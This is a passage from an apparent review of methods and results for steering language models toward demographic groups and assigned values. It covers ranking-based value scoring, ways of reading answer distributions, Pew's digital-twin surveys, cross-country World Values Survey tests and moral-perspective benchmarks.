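2. Have a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, rank the reply and the five texts from most supportive to most opposed.
3. Repeat with new texts until there are three rankings.
4. Find the score for the reply that makes these rankings most likely, and convert it to the −10 to +10 scale.

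The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and a weight $w_i = e^{\theta_i}$. The probability that $n$ texts finish in the order 1, 2, ..., $n$ is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n} \times \frac{w_2}{w_2 + \dots + w_n} \times \dots \times \frac{w_{n-1}}{w_{n-1} + w_n}.$$

The ranking is filled from the top down, and each remaining text's chance of taking the next place is its share of the total weight of the remaining texts. If there are only two texts and one is stronger by 1, the stronger one comes first 73% of the time. The strengths of the database texts are fixed at their known values, so only the reply's strength is unknown.

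Kim and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values:

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips between judge models | 48% | 29% |
| Average variance between judge models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average change when the prompt is paraphrased | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

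A sign flip means that judges disagree on whether a text supports or opposes the value. Ranking reduces these flips a lot, but 29% is still high. Many of them presumably involve nearly neutral texts, where a small change in score can flip the sign. In a separate study with 25 human evaluators, the database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while the ratings of four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

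The method seems to be an improvement, but it has limits. Kim and colleagues fit the scores separately for each value, so a 6 for security and a 6 for hedonism do not mean equal strength. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the ten models they tested for steerability, and it may rate its own style more favorably. The human evaluators judged what the texts express, so their agreement doesn't show that people who hold a value would give these replies.

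For steering, Kim and colleagues report the "steering gain", which is the score of the steered reply minus the score of the default one. This again measures how far the score moved, although their own definition of steerability requires the reply to score near the requested strength. If a prompt asks for "slightly values" (3 to 7 in the database), a reply that scores 9 has a larger gain than one that scores 5, even though only the 5 is in the requested range.

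Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, score this kind of miss by placing the starting text, the requested result and the actual result as points in a space with one dimension per attribute. They split the gap between the requested and actual results into miscalibration, which is going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes at right angles to that direction. They divide miscalibration by the size of the requested change and side effects by the size of the actual change. Suppose a tester asks for 4 more points of security and no other change, and the reply gains 5 points of security and loses 3 of self-direction. Miscalibration is 1/4 = 0.25 and the side-effect score is $3/\sqrt{5^2+3^2} \approx 0.51$.

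Chang and colleagues measured side effects in rewriting texts, for instance whether a model asked to make a text more formal also makes it longer. Scoring values this way needs more care because some values tend to move in opposite directions. Self-direction lies opposite security on Schwartz's circle, so a tester who counts a drop in security as a side effect of raising self-direction would penalize the model for behaving like a person. The target should include the changes in other values that human data predict.

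### How the tester reads the model's answers

Calculating a distance requires a distribution from the model, and Meister and colleagues compared three ways to get one. They read the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters as its next token, had it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asked it to state percentages. The figures below are average total variation from real groups' answers, so lower is better. A guess that splits probability equally between all the options scores 0.363.

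| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

The ranking of the three models reverses when they are scored by stated percentages instead of token probabilities, even though the groups and questions are the same. GPT-4 is the best by stated percentages, but by token probabilities it is the worst and does far worse than giving every answer equal probability.

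Part of the reason is that token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. Meister and colleagues demonstrated this by telling models to simulate a biased coin and giving the bias in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still far off, while sequences and stated percentages were much closer. Temperature scaling, a correction that spreads out overconfident probabilities, reduced GPT-4's distance on the survey questions from 0.550 to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3.

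The "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the percentage by which a model's distance from a group's true distribution grows when it writes a sequence of answers instead of stating percentages. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because thirty random draws from the true distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average. A model can also avoid that sampling error without simulating anyone, by counting out answers to fit the percentages. For our older residents, it could write "more" 21 times, "the same" 6 times and "fewer" 3 times, and match the group exactly.

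Later work mostly agrees that token probabilities are a poor choice. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of reading answers from ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. It simulated individual respondents and then averaged their answers by group. Stated distributions matched the groups significantly better than first-token probabilities in three of the four surveys, with no clear difference in the fourth. Letting models reason first did not consistently help.

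Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text. They measured agreement between a model's answers across these versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, agreement was only 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.60 for stated distributions. It was 0.74 when the model picked a single option from a restricted list, so the readout that matched groups best was not the most stable.

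Even accuracy on the most common answer depends on whether the prediction is taken from the model's stated percentages or from its token probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases where the two disagree on the most likely answer for the same group and question.

Repeated sampling seems the most natural readout because it records what users would get, but testers often draw too few samples. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds one of its distributions from five answers, drawn at a temperature of 0.7. With five draws, a model that matched our older residents perfectly would have a 59% chance of never answering "fewer cameras", and would then seem to have omitted the minority view. A temperature below 1 also adds bias by making likely answers more likely. At 0.7, a model with probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) produces answers at rates of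 about (0.81, 0.14, 0.05).

A large sample of simulated people can give less precise estimates than its size suggests. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) calculates that 500 independent yes-or-no draws give an average error of 1.8 percentage points when the true share is 50%. But if many of the 500 simulated people share the same prompt, the draws are not independent and the effective sample is smaller. With an effective sample of 57, the average error is 5.3 points.

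The right measure depends on the claim being tested. Asking a model what percentage of a group gives each answer directly tests whether it knows how the group is divided. Testing whether it can stand in for members of the group requires looking at the answers it gives in that role, because a model can state the group's percentages correctly and still give the same answer every time.

### Wordings, questions and survey error

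With any scoring method, a result for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt in earlier research and tests them on 15 demographic groups. Some address the model ("You are a...") and others use the third person or an interview format. A prompt may state the group, list its attributes or only hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Testers should try several wordings and report the spread of results. For example, a gain of 0.15 with one wording and a loss of 0.05 with another would be weak evidence that the model reproduces the group's opinions accurately.

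Wu and Bodhwani also want tests to include questions on which groups barely differ. If 61% of older residents and 60% of younger ones want more cameras, a faithful model should answer almost identically whichever group it is assigned. A model that relies on stereotypes may give answers that differ more than the groups do. Many tests would miss this because they choose questions on which groups disagree, as Santurkar and colleagues did for their steering test. On such questions, exaggerating differences can even improve a model's score.

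The human reference also has sampling error. As *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) explains, even a perfect simulator would not score a distance of zero, because the survey reached only some members of the group. If the true shares of a group giving each of three answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected total variation distance between those shares and the shares in a random sample is about 0.07 with 40 respondents and 0.015 with 1,000. Narrow groups therefore look harder to simulate than they are. A model may seem worse at answering as older Black women than as women in general only because the survey interviewed fewer older Black women.

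One way to estimate this floor is to split a group's respondents at random and measure the distance between the halves. Each half has only half the people, and both contain noise, so the distance is roughly double what the full sample would give. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) instead repeatedly redraws respondents from the survey with replacement and measures how far each redrawn sample is from the original. If two models differ by less than this floor, the survey is probably too small to show which is more faithful.

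Sampling error also distorts scores for flattening and caricature, because chance differences between samples make groups look further apart than they are. In the survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), about a fifth of the variance between societies' average ratings was sampling noise. A model that reproduced the true differences exactly would appear to shrink their standard deviation by about a tenth, so the paper removes this noise before measuring how much the models compress the differences.

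## Results for demographic groups

Telling a model which group to answer for usually brings its answers a little closer to that group's real opinions, but the match often stays poor and the answers tend to caricature the group. Researchers first reported this for models that are now obsolete. In 2026 the Pew Research Center gave much stronger models far longer descriptions of people, and the simulated answers still differed from the real ones by about 12 percentage points on average.

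### OpinionQA

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any unsteered model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, changed whose opinions OpenAI's models matched. The base model davinci matched liberal and very conservative respondents about equally well, with alignments of 0.774 and 0.772 out of 1. In text-davinci-003, which had the extra training, alignment fell to 0.721 for liberal respondents and 0.661 for very conservative ones. All nine models did badly at matching people aged 65 or older, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the workers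 who gave feedback for OpenAI's InstructGPT models were 65 or older. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models had no such feedback and also matched older people poorly.

In the steering test, most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the assigned group's opinions, but those of OpenAI's ada did not. The gain was roughly the same for every group, so every model still matched some groups better than others. After steering, text-davinci-002 had the smallest disparity.

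We would also expect a uniform gain if the labels had very little effect, because keeping the best of three formats inflates every group's score.

### Labels, examples and human guesses

In tests by Meister and colleagues, example questions usually helped more than a label alone, probably because real survey answers can correct a model's mistakes about a group, which a label can't do.

Both kinds of steering also helped more on OpinionQA's political and social questions than on questions about which books people would read. Party labels are associated with well-known positions on guns or abortion, but it is less clear what they imply about interest in a history of the Revolutionary War.

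Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate how the groups would answer. On the political and book questions combined, the workers' estimates differed from the real answers by an average total variation of 0.250. GPT-4's stated percentages were closer, at 0.204, and GPT-3.5's were slightly further off than the workers', at 0.259. Meister and colleagues point out that people are known to be bad at predicting the views of the other party. The workers' guesses would be a poor substitute for a survey, and the best models were only modestly more accurate.

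### Pew's digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent modeled on a real one. Pew Research Center created twins for members of its American Trends Panel, a nationally representative group of randomly selected US adults. The twins took three surveys that the members had taken in 2026, with 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

Each twin's prompt started from a demographic profile that included age, race, education and party, as well as details such as county of residence, religious attendance, union membership and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024. Pew added 71 variables from the same person's answers to a 2025 survey of political attitudes. These covered general outlook, such as whether most people can be trusted, and specific issues, such as transgender athletes or cuts to future Social Security benefits.

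The prompt also contained an "expert reflection", in which GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, described what the profile might imply about the person. In one reflection, it wrote that a young graduate who was online "almost constantly" probably came across a wide range of news sources.

The twins answered one question at a time, and Pew fed each answer back into the prompt so that later answers could stay consistent with it. Each twin saw the questions in the same order and language as its human counterpart, and Pew could give it the same survey weight. The two samples therefore represent the same mix of people, so a gap between their answers can't come from a difference in who was polled.

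Pew ran the January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, each set to low reasoning. Pew had also used that survey to test different setups, so the January results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

### How far off the twins were

The twins' percentages differed from the panel's by about 12 points on average over nearly 300 questions. Smith reports larger errors for some groups than for others:

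| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Republicans | 16.1 |
| Democrats | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| White adults | 12.5 |

All four figures are above the overall average, presumably because errors in different groups partly cancel when Pew combines the groups. For example, the twins overstated agreement that the US was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran by 29 points among Republicans and understated it by 9 points among Democrats. The figure for all adults was off by only 10 points, so a tester who checked only that figure would miss most of the error.

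The twins were no more accurate on questions that had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, even though models could have learned the past results in training. Pew Research Center found an average error of 12 points on these as well, across more than 120 questions. The twins' approval of President Trump was 46% in both January and April, while the panel's fell from 37% to 34%. Approval in Pew's surveys was last near the twins' level in February 2025, when it was 47%. In April, the twins' approval was close to the panel's among Democrats (8% against 5%) but much higher among Republicans (88% against 69%).

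These errors measure how far the twins ended up from the panel. They are not comparable with the gains in OpinionQA, which measure improvement over the models' default behavior.

### Exaggerated gaps and near-unanimity

Pew found both forms of caricature. As Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, puts it, synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The table compares the share of each party giving an answer, with people who lean toward a party included in it:

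| Answer | Panel: Rep. / Dem. | Gap | Twins: Rep. / Dem. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump (April) | 69% / 5% | 64 | 88% / 8% | 80 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 67% / 9% | 58 | 93% / 9% | 84 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 65% / 19% | 46 | 94% / 10% | 84 |
| Conflict will leave Iranians worse off | 17% / 56% | 39 | 13% / 94% | 81 |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 67% / 11% | 56 | 35% / 1% | 34 |
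| Acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 60% / 88% | 28 | 72% / 99% | 27 |

On the first four questions, the gap between the parties was much larger among the twins than among real people. On face coverings it was smaller, because the twins badly underestimated Republican support. So the twins often exaggerate party differences, but not always, and a correction that only pulled the parties together would make the face-covering result worse.

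A wider gap between groups often comes with less disagreement inside them. Suppose the two parties are the same size, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them give a certain answer. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of those shares, the total variance in answers splits into a part between the parties and a part within them:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{2}.$$

On the question about civilian casualties, differences between the parties accounted for 22% of the variance in answers among the real people on the panel, but 71% among their twins. The rest was disagreement between members of the same party. The panel's shares for the two parties were 0.65 and 0.19, which give a between-party variance of 0.053 out of a total of 0.244. The twins' shares were 0.94 and 0.10, which give 0.176 out of 0.250.

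On questions without an obvious partisan answer, nearly all the twins sometimes gave the same response. Pew Research Center reports that 98% of them said China benefits more than the US from trade between the two countries. In the panel, 42% said so, 24% thought both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% thought the US benefits more. All of the twins said China's global influence had been growing, compared with 62% of real adults.

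The twins often left out rare answers entirely. 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. The pattern held for questions about everyday life as well as politics. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, though 5% of the panel did, and 1% of twins reported having visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13% of the panel.

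The kind of caricature also depended on the model. In the January comparison, Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives an average error of 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. That is a small difference, but the two models portrayed Trump's 2024 voters very differently:

| View of Trump among his 2024 voters | Panel | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
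|---|---|---|---|
| Approve very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Approve not so strongly | 19% | 53% | 9% |

In both models' simulations, almost all the voters approved, but GPT-5.1's approved strongly, while about half of Opus's approved only mildly. Across the survey, GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of answer scales and Opus the middle. The models could also disagree about a group's majority view. In the panel, 74% of Republicans viewed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favorably. Opus estimated 85%, but GPT-5.1 estimated that 63% viewed him *unfavorably*.

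The two models rarely succeeded on the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists only a few as within 5 points for both, including whether people have a retirement account. Since both models were simulating the same people, much of the caricature must come from the models rather than the profiles.

### Why models caricature groups

One likely cause is that a model tends to give the most probable answer for each person, even if it predicts that similar people disagree. For example, a model might correctly estimate that 70% of people with a typical Republican profile support a policy, and 20% of people with a typical Democratic profile do. If every twin gives the most probable answer for its profile, all the Republican twins support the policy and all the Democratic twins oppose it. The gap between the parties grows from 50 points to 100, and the disagreement within each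 party disappears.

Pew hoped to avoid uniform answers by having each twin answer independently, so that similar twins could differ. But their answers will still vary little if the model gives one answer a very high probability for that kind of person. On trade with China, "China benefits more" was the most common answer in the panel, so choosing the most likely answer for each twin could easily raise its share from 42% to 98%.

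Training on human feedback may make models favor one answer more strongly. Santurkar and colleagues blamed this training for text-davinci-003's tendency to reduce a group's range of views to one. Their evidence comes mainly from one old model, but it fits the knowledge-to-simulation gap that Meister and colleagues measured in later models. Those models stated the percentage of a group that gave each answer more accurately than they simulated it.

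Overconfidence can't explain all of Pew's results, because the twins were sometimes wrong about which answer was common. Among the twins, 77% said Canada's influence was getting weaker, compared with 23% of real Americans. Most real Republicans accepted face coverings for immigration officers, but most Republican twins did not.

Some of these mistakes come from old information. Pew found that the twins did particularly poorly on events after the model's training data ended, though they also missed earlier shifts. Other mistakes may come from stereotypes. Meister and colleagues suggest that models steered with a label lack key information about the group and so portray its members as less nuanced and more polarized than they are. Pew's twins were based on much more than a label, but the expert reflections could have reintroduced stereotypes. If GPT-5.1 drew the same inference about everyone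 who was young, educated and often online, it would have made those twins more alike.

### Results across countries

Outside the US, most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked eight models to give a percentage for each answer to 144 of the survey's questions, then compared those percentages with the responses in 66 countries and regions. It used the same 0-to-1 alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues. By default, GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.862.

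Scores varied widely between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but only 0.786 for Egypt. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was a closer match than DeepSeek-R1's answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large amount of English and Spanish text online favors countries such as the United States and Chile. But DeepSeek-R1 also matched Slovakia and Mongolia well and was not especially close to China, where its developer is based, so the amount of text in a country's language can't be the only factor.

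Liu and colleagues then steered the models toward ten countries. They report detailed scores for China and Germany, averaged here over the eight models:

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Country label | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Label and five examples | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Label and five examples, in the country's language | 0.877 | 0.890 |

The label improved results for both countries by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed, much as in OpinionQA. With examples in English, the gap closed. For GPT-5, the label alone narrowed the gap from 0.048 to 0.018. The similar gains across groups seen in 2023 may therefore reflect a weakness that is fading in newer models, though this comparison covers only two countries.

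How the prompt mentions the country matters as well. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, with prompts for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt said that the *user* came from the country. Another told the model to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Each cell below shows how far the answers moved from the default, followed by how much closer they came to the country's real answers:

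| Model | User is from the country | Answer as a resident | Predict a resident's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / +0.007 | 0.193 / +0.031 | 0.261 / +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / +0.018 | 0.192 / +0.019 | 0.209 / +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / +0.038 | 0.216 / +0.059 | 0.238 / +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / +0.020 | 0.255 / +0.034 |

In every cell, the movement is far larger than the gain in fidelity. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini it beat role-play in all 13 combinations. Gemini's figures need some caution because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts. Each model gave only one answer to each question, which also limits the scores. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the best possible single answer is 0.40 away from that split.

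The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and on democracy. Jordan showed the greatest improvement for three of the models. A country's reputation is a fairly good guide to opinion on the topics and in the places with the largest gains, so a model could gain a lot by relying on stereotypes that happen to be roughly right. Wedgwood and colleagues warn against treating movement toward survey averages as faithful representation. They cite Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that prompts about a country led a model to give stereotyped justifications, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who argue that replacing human participants with models can misportray identity groups.

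Studies disagree on whether using a country's language improves the match. Liu and colleagues found that switching to it improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, language alone changed the match very little, by between −0.034 and +0.012. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which can register smaller shifts in opinion than a single answer can.

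Chae and colleagues found that prompting can flatten the differences between countries, whereas Pew found that models exaggerated the differences between American parties. Perhaps training data contains so much about Republicans and Democrats that a party label triggers strong associations, while many country labels trigger weaker ones and leave the model near an average view. No study here tests this directly. Whatever the explanation, these results don't support a general claim that models exaggerate group differences.

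In both settings, however, simulated people tend to be too similar. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes people to the model by values taken from real survey respondents instead of by nationality. This improved predictions, especially for countries that models represent poorly. The answers were still much less diverse than human ones, so the researchers then spread them out without changing the average. This correction can restore some of the missing disagreement, but it can't fix a wrong average, as with Trump's approval rating.

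### Would better methods or newer models help?

People who want to use simulated respondents can fairly object that Pew chose a hard version of the task. Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for a group's percentages is generally more accurate than adding up the answers of individual twins. Wedgwood and colleagues' results for prediction also suggest this. Pew chose twins because they allow consistent breakdowns by age, race or party, and show where a model goes wrong.

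Pew's figure of 12 points may overstate the error for someone who only wants a rough estimate of a group's opinions. But a researcher who wants to know how views on immigration relate to income and religion needs individual answers that fit together, which direct estimates of percentages don't provide. A model asked for percentages would also lack information about changes in opinion since its training.

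The defense that richer profiles would help is weaker, because Pew's profiles were already very detailed. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a similar attempt to build the strongest system the company could. The system reproduced the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and on breakdowns by subgroup. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and Pew also believes in the value of human polling. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) adds some support from outside the polling business, reporting on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modeled on.

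Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* reports an earlier Verasight test in which the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. An error of 4 points might be tolerable for some purposes, but the average error for demographic subgroups was 8 points, and errors were larger on questions that went beyond the models' training data.

As Pew concedes, newer models may well do better than the two it tested, and GPT-5's results for China and Germany suggest that labels can become more useful as models improve. But an update can also change earlier results. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* gave ChatGPT personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked how warmly they felt toward various groups. The same prompt produced a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April. A model that passes a test on one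 group therefore needs retesting after an update.

Elections provide a check that doesn't depend on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with the results of 14 races in November 2026. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large misses. The gap between them is much smaller than Pew's results would suggest, but party vote is probably among the easiest things to predict from a political profile, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely.

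## Results for assigned values and moral perspectives

Current models usually shift their answers toward a value when a prompt tells them to hold it. The strength of the shift is harder to control. When a prompt lists several values, the strongest one tends to outweigh the others.

### Naming a value

Models failed a much simpler test in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The researchers gave them a 21-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure Schwartz's values, added the name of one value at a time to the prompt, and measured how much each name changed the answers. On an item about universalism, the word "universalism" should change the answer more than "hedonism" or "power". They ranked the relevant value's effect from 0, if all 11 other values had more effect, to 11, if none did. A steerable model would score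 close to 11, and a model that reacted equally to any value word would average 5.5. The unrelated values tended to have more effect than the relevant one, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the models were not steerable to these values.

A single word is a poor instruction because it doesn't define the value or indicate how much the person cares about it. A low rank means that other words had more effect, though the right word may still have had some. The comparison with unrelated words was still important, because a tester who had tried only "universalism" and seen the answers change might have mistaken the change for steering.

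### One value at four strengths

By 2026, fuller prompts and newer models gave much better results. Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 questions, 100 from each of five datasets that include opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. Their 32 values were Schwartz's ten, plus humility and "face" (one's public image); six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty; seven duties, such as gratitude; and seven kinds of human rights. Each model answered in at most 100 words, first with no value assigned and then with a value assigned at each of the four strengths, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Scores run from −10 to +10.

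Most models moved in the requested direction, though Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially under negative steering. The size of the steering gain, or change from the default score, also depended on the value:

| Values | Told to hold the value | Told to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, several moral foundations | Hardly any change | Hardly any change |
| Hedonism, most rights | Clear rise | Small fall |
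| Security | Little room to rise | Clear fall |
| Many other Schwartz values and duties | Clear rise | Clear fall |

Security has little room to rise because the models already express a lot of it by default. Conformity is harder to explain. In a smaller test, the models still scored 4.7 on conformity when the prompt told them to reject it, which means their replies supported it. When the prompt instead rejected two parts of conformity, following rules and not upsetting other people, the score fell to −1.7. So the models could express the rejection, but they didn't when given the general definition. That definition includes not harming others, which may be hard to get a model to reject in one step.

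When sample texts replaced the named value, the models stayed in roughly the same order, but the largest shifts were smaller. Steering also shifted the models in the same direction in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, in a test of three values on three models.

Some of the movement looks excessive. The gains were about as large on the questions least related to a value as on the most related ones. Someone who values tradition might mention it when discussing a wedding, but probably not when discussing a parking fine. A model that mentions tradition in both answers gets a high steering gain for each, although only the wedding answer resembles what such a person would say.

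The effect of an assigned value also fades during a conversation. Kim and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence at the start of a 100-question conversation, then gave no reminders. Both models drifted back toward neutral, slightly faster when told to reject benevolence. Gains on single questions may therefore overstate how well a model keeps an assigned value through a long conversation.

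### Several values at once

People hold many values, so Kim and colleagues also assigned them in combination. The effects of two similar values were roughly additive. When the prompt assigned strong benevolence and slight universalism, the reply leaned toward benevolence, and swapping the strengths shifted it toward universalism.

When assigned two conflicting values, the models tended to favor one. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often lowered one score a lot and left the other nearly unchanged or raised it slightly. Someone who rejects both is unusual but possible (an ascetic who ignores convention, for instance), so the failure can't be explained by the request being impossible.

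The five-value test set one strong positive target, two slight positive targets, one slight negative target and one strong negative target, then rotated them among the values. The strong positive target largely determined the result. Negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. When the prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, universalism pulled benevolence back toward neutral, which makes some sense because the two are neighbors on Schwartz's circle. But strong universalism could also lower conformity when the prompt asked for slightly more of it, which human data give little reason to expect because conformity is only two places from universalism on the circle.

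One published prompt describes a person who strongly values pleasure, strongly rejects excitement, slightly values success and control over others, and slightly rejects independence. The question is whether this person would give a large sum to charity or keep it for a luxury. All six models in the published sample chose the luxury. Phi-4 gave the dislike of excitement as one reason, because it treated donating as a change. But a person who valued only pleasure would presumably choose the luxury too, so we can't tell from this question whether the models used the other four values. To test whether models combine values, we need questions where dropping one of the values would change the answer.

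### Value profiles against group labels

On OpinionQA, the value profiles that Kim and colleagues built predicted groups' most common answers better on average than labels did, for all three models they tested. Each cell below gives accuracy with the label, then with the profile, in percent:

| Model | All attributes | Region | Education | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6 → 59.1 | 56.7 → 59.7 | 58.3 → 60.8 | 58.1 → 61.6 | 57.1 → 59.3 |
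| Phi-4 | 51.2 → 55.7 | 60.3 → 57.2 | 57.5 → 56.2 | 42.8 → 52.5 | 44.5 → 57.4 |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8 → 59.1 | 62.5 → 58.7 | 58.8 → 56.2 | 48.9 → 60.4 | 57.7 → 58.8 |

Phi-4's gain with profiles comes almost entirely from race and religion, where its accuracy with labels was very low. Across the other six attributes, its simple average is 56.1% with labels and 55.8% with profiles. GLM-4 did better with labels than with profiles on region, education, ideology and party. Only Qwen3 did better with profiles on every attribute.

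The comparison also favors profiles because Kim and colleagues built each one from some of the group's own survey answers, while a label gives the model no survey data. The gain might come from those answers and have little to do with expressing them as values. Adding a few of the same answers to the label, as Meister and colleagues did, would be a fairer baseline. Assigning the wrong group's profile would be a useful check here too, since a profile might only make the model better at predicting the answers of Americans in general.

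### Judging a situation from a moral perspective

Value Kaleidoscope uses a narrower task, in which the model reads a scenario and decides whether a given moral perspective supports the act, opposes it or does neither. The correct answer is the label for what the perspective implies, so the model doesn't need to know how people who hold the value are divided.

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, models reasoned step by step before answering (a "chain of thought"). GPT-4.1 was right 76.5% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 65.5% and Llama 3 8B 62.4%. Leaving out the cases labeled "neither" raised these scores to 80.7%, 71.4% and 68.2%, so part of the difficulty is recognizing when a value doesn't apply. Training that rewarded only correct final answers brought both small models to about 81% on the full task. Much of their original error was therefore avoidable,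 though some of the gain may come from learning how this dataset assigns labels.

The same study tested demographic labels on OpinionQA, where GPT-4.1 predicted the group's most common answer 66.3% of the time. When every answer category counted equally, the figure dropped to 49.0%. The drop on Value Kaleidoscope was much smaller, from 76.5% to 72.3%. A high overall score on survey questions can thus depend heavily on the answers that come up most often.

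In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of moral foundations at different levels. They used the Moral Integrity Corpus, which contains questions from the forum AskReddit and chatbot replies to them. Three crowd workers annotated each reply with a moral rule of thumb, the foundations the rule involves, and whether the reply agrees with the rule. For each foundation, a worker's annotation counts as +1 if the reply agrees with a rule involving that foundation, −1 if the reply disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The reply's label for that foundation is $(s+3)/6$, where $s$ is the sum of the three values, so labels run from 0 to 1.

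The tester then sets a target level for one or more foundations, and the correct reply is the one whose labels are closest to it. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. Reply A has labels of 5/6 and 4/6, and reply B has 3/6 and 1/6. Their distances from the target are

$$d_A = \sqrt{(1/6)^2+(4/6)^2} \approx 0.69, \qquad d_B = \sqrt{(3/6)^2+(1/6)^2} \approx 0.53.$$

B is correct, although it is neutral on care. The correct reply is the better of those available, even if nobody with those values would write it.

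With the target in the system prompt, Llama 3.2 3B was right 50.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 54.1%, averaged over 60 targets, which is close to random choice. Adding examples of correct choices didn't help. Adams and colleagues did better by having the model score all the candidate replies on one foundation at a time, with labeled examples as a guide, and then using a formula to pick the reply closest to the target. With several samples per question, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 55.1% to 58.1%.

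The split also reduced a bias in the models' choices. By default they preferred replies with high moral labels, so it was hard to prompt them to a target of zero on all six foundations. The scoring method did about equally well at both extremes. But with this method the model only judges replies and never has to adopt a perspective, so success shows that it can recognize a value, which is easier than answering according to it.

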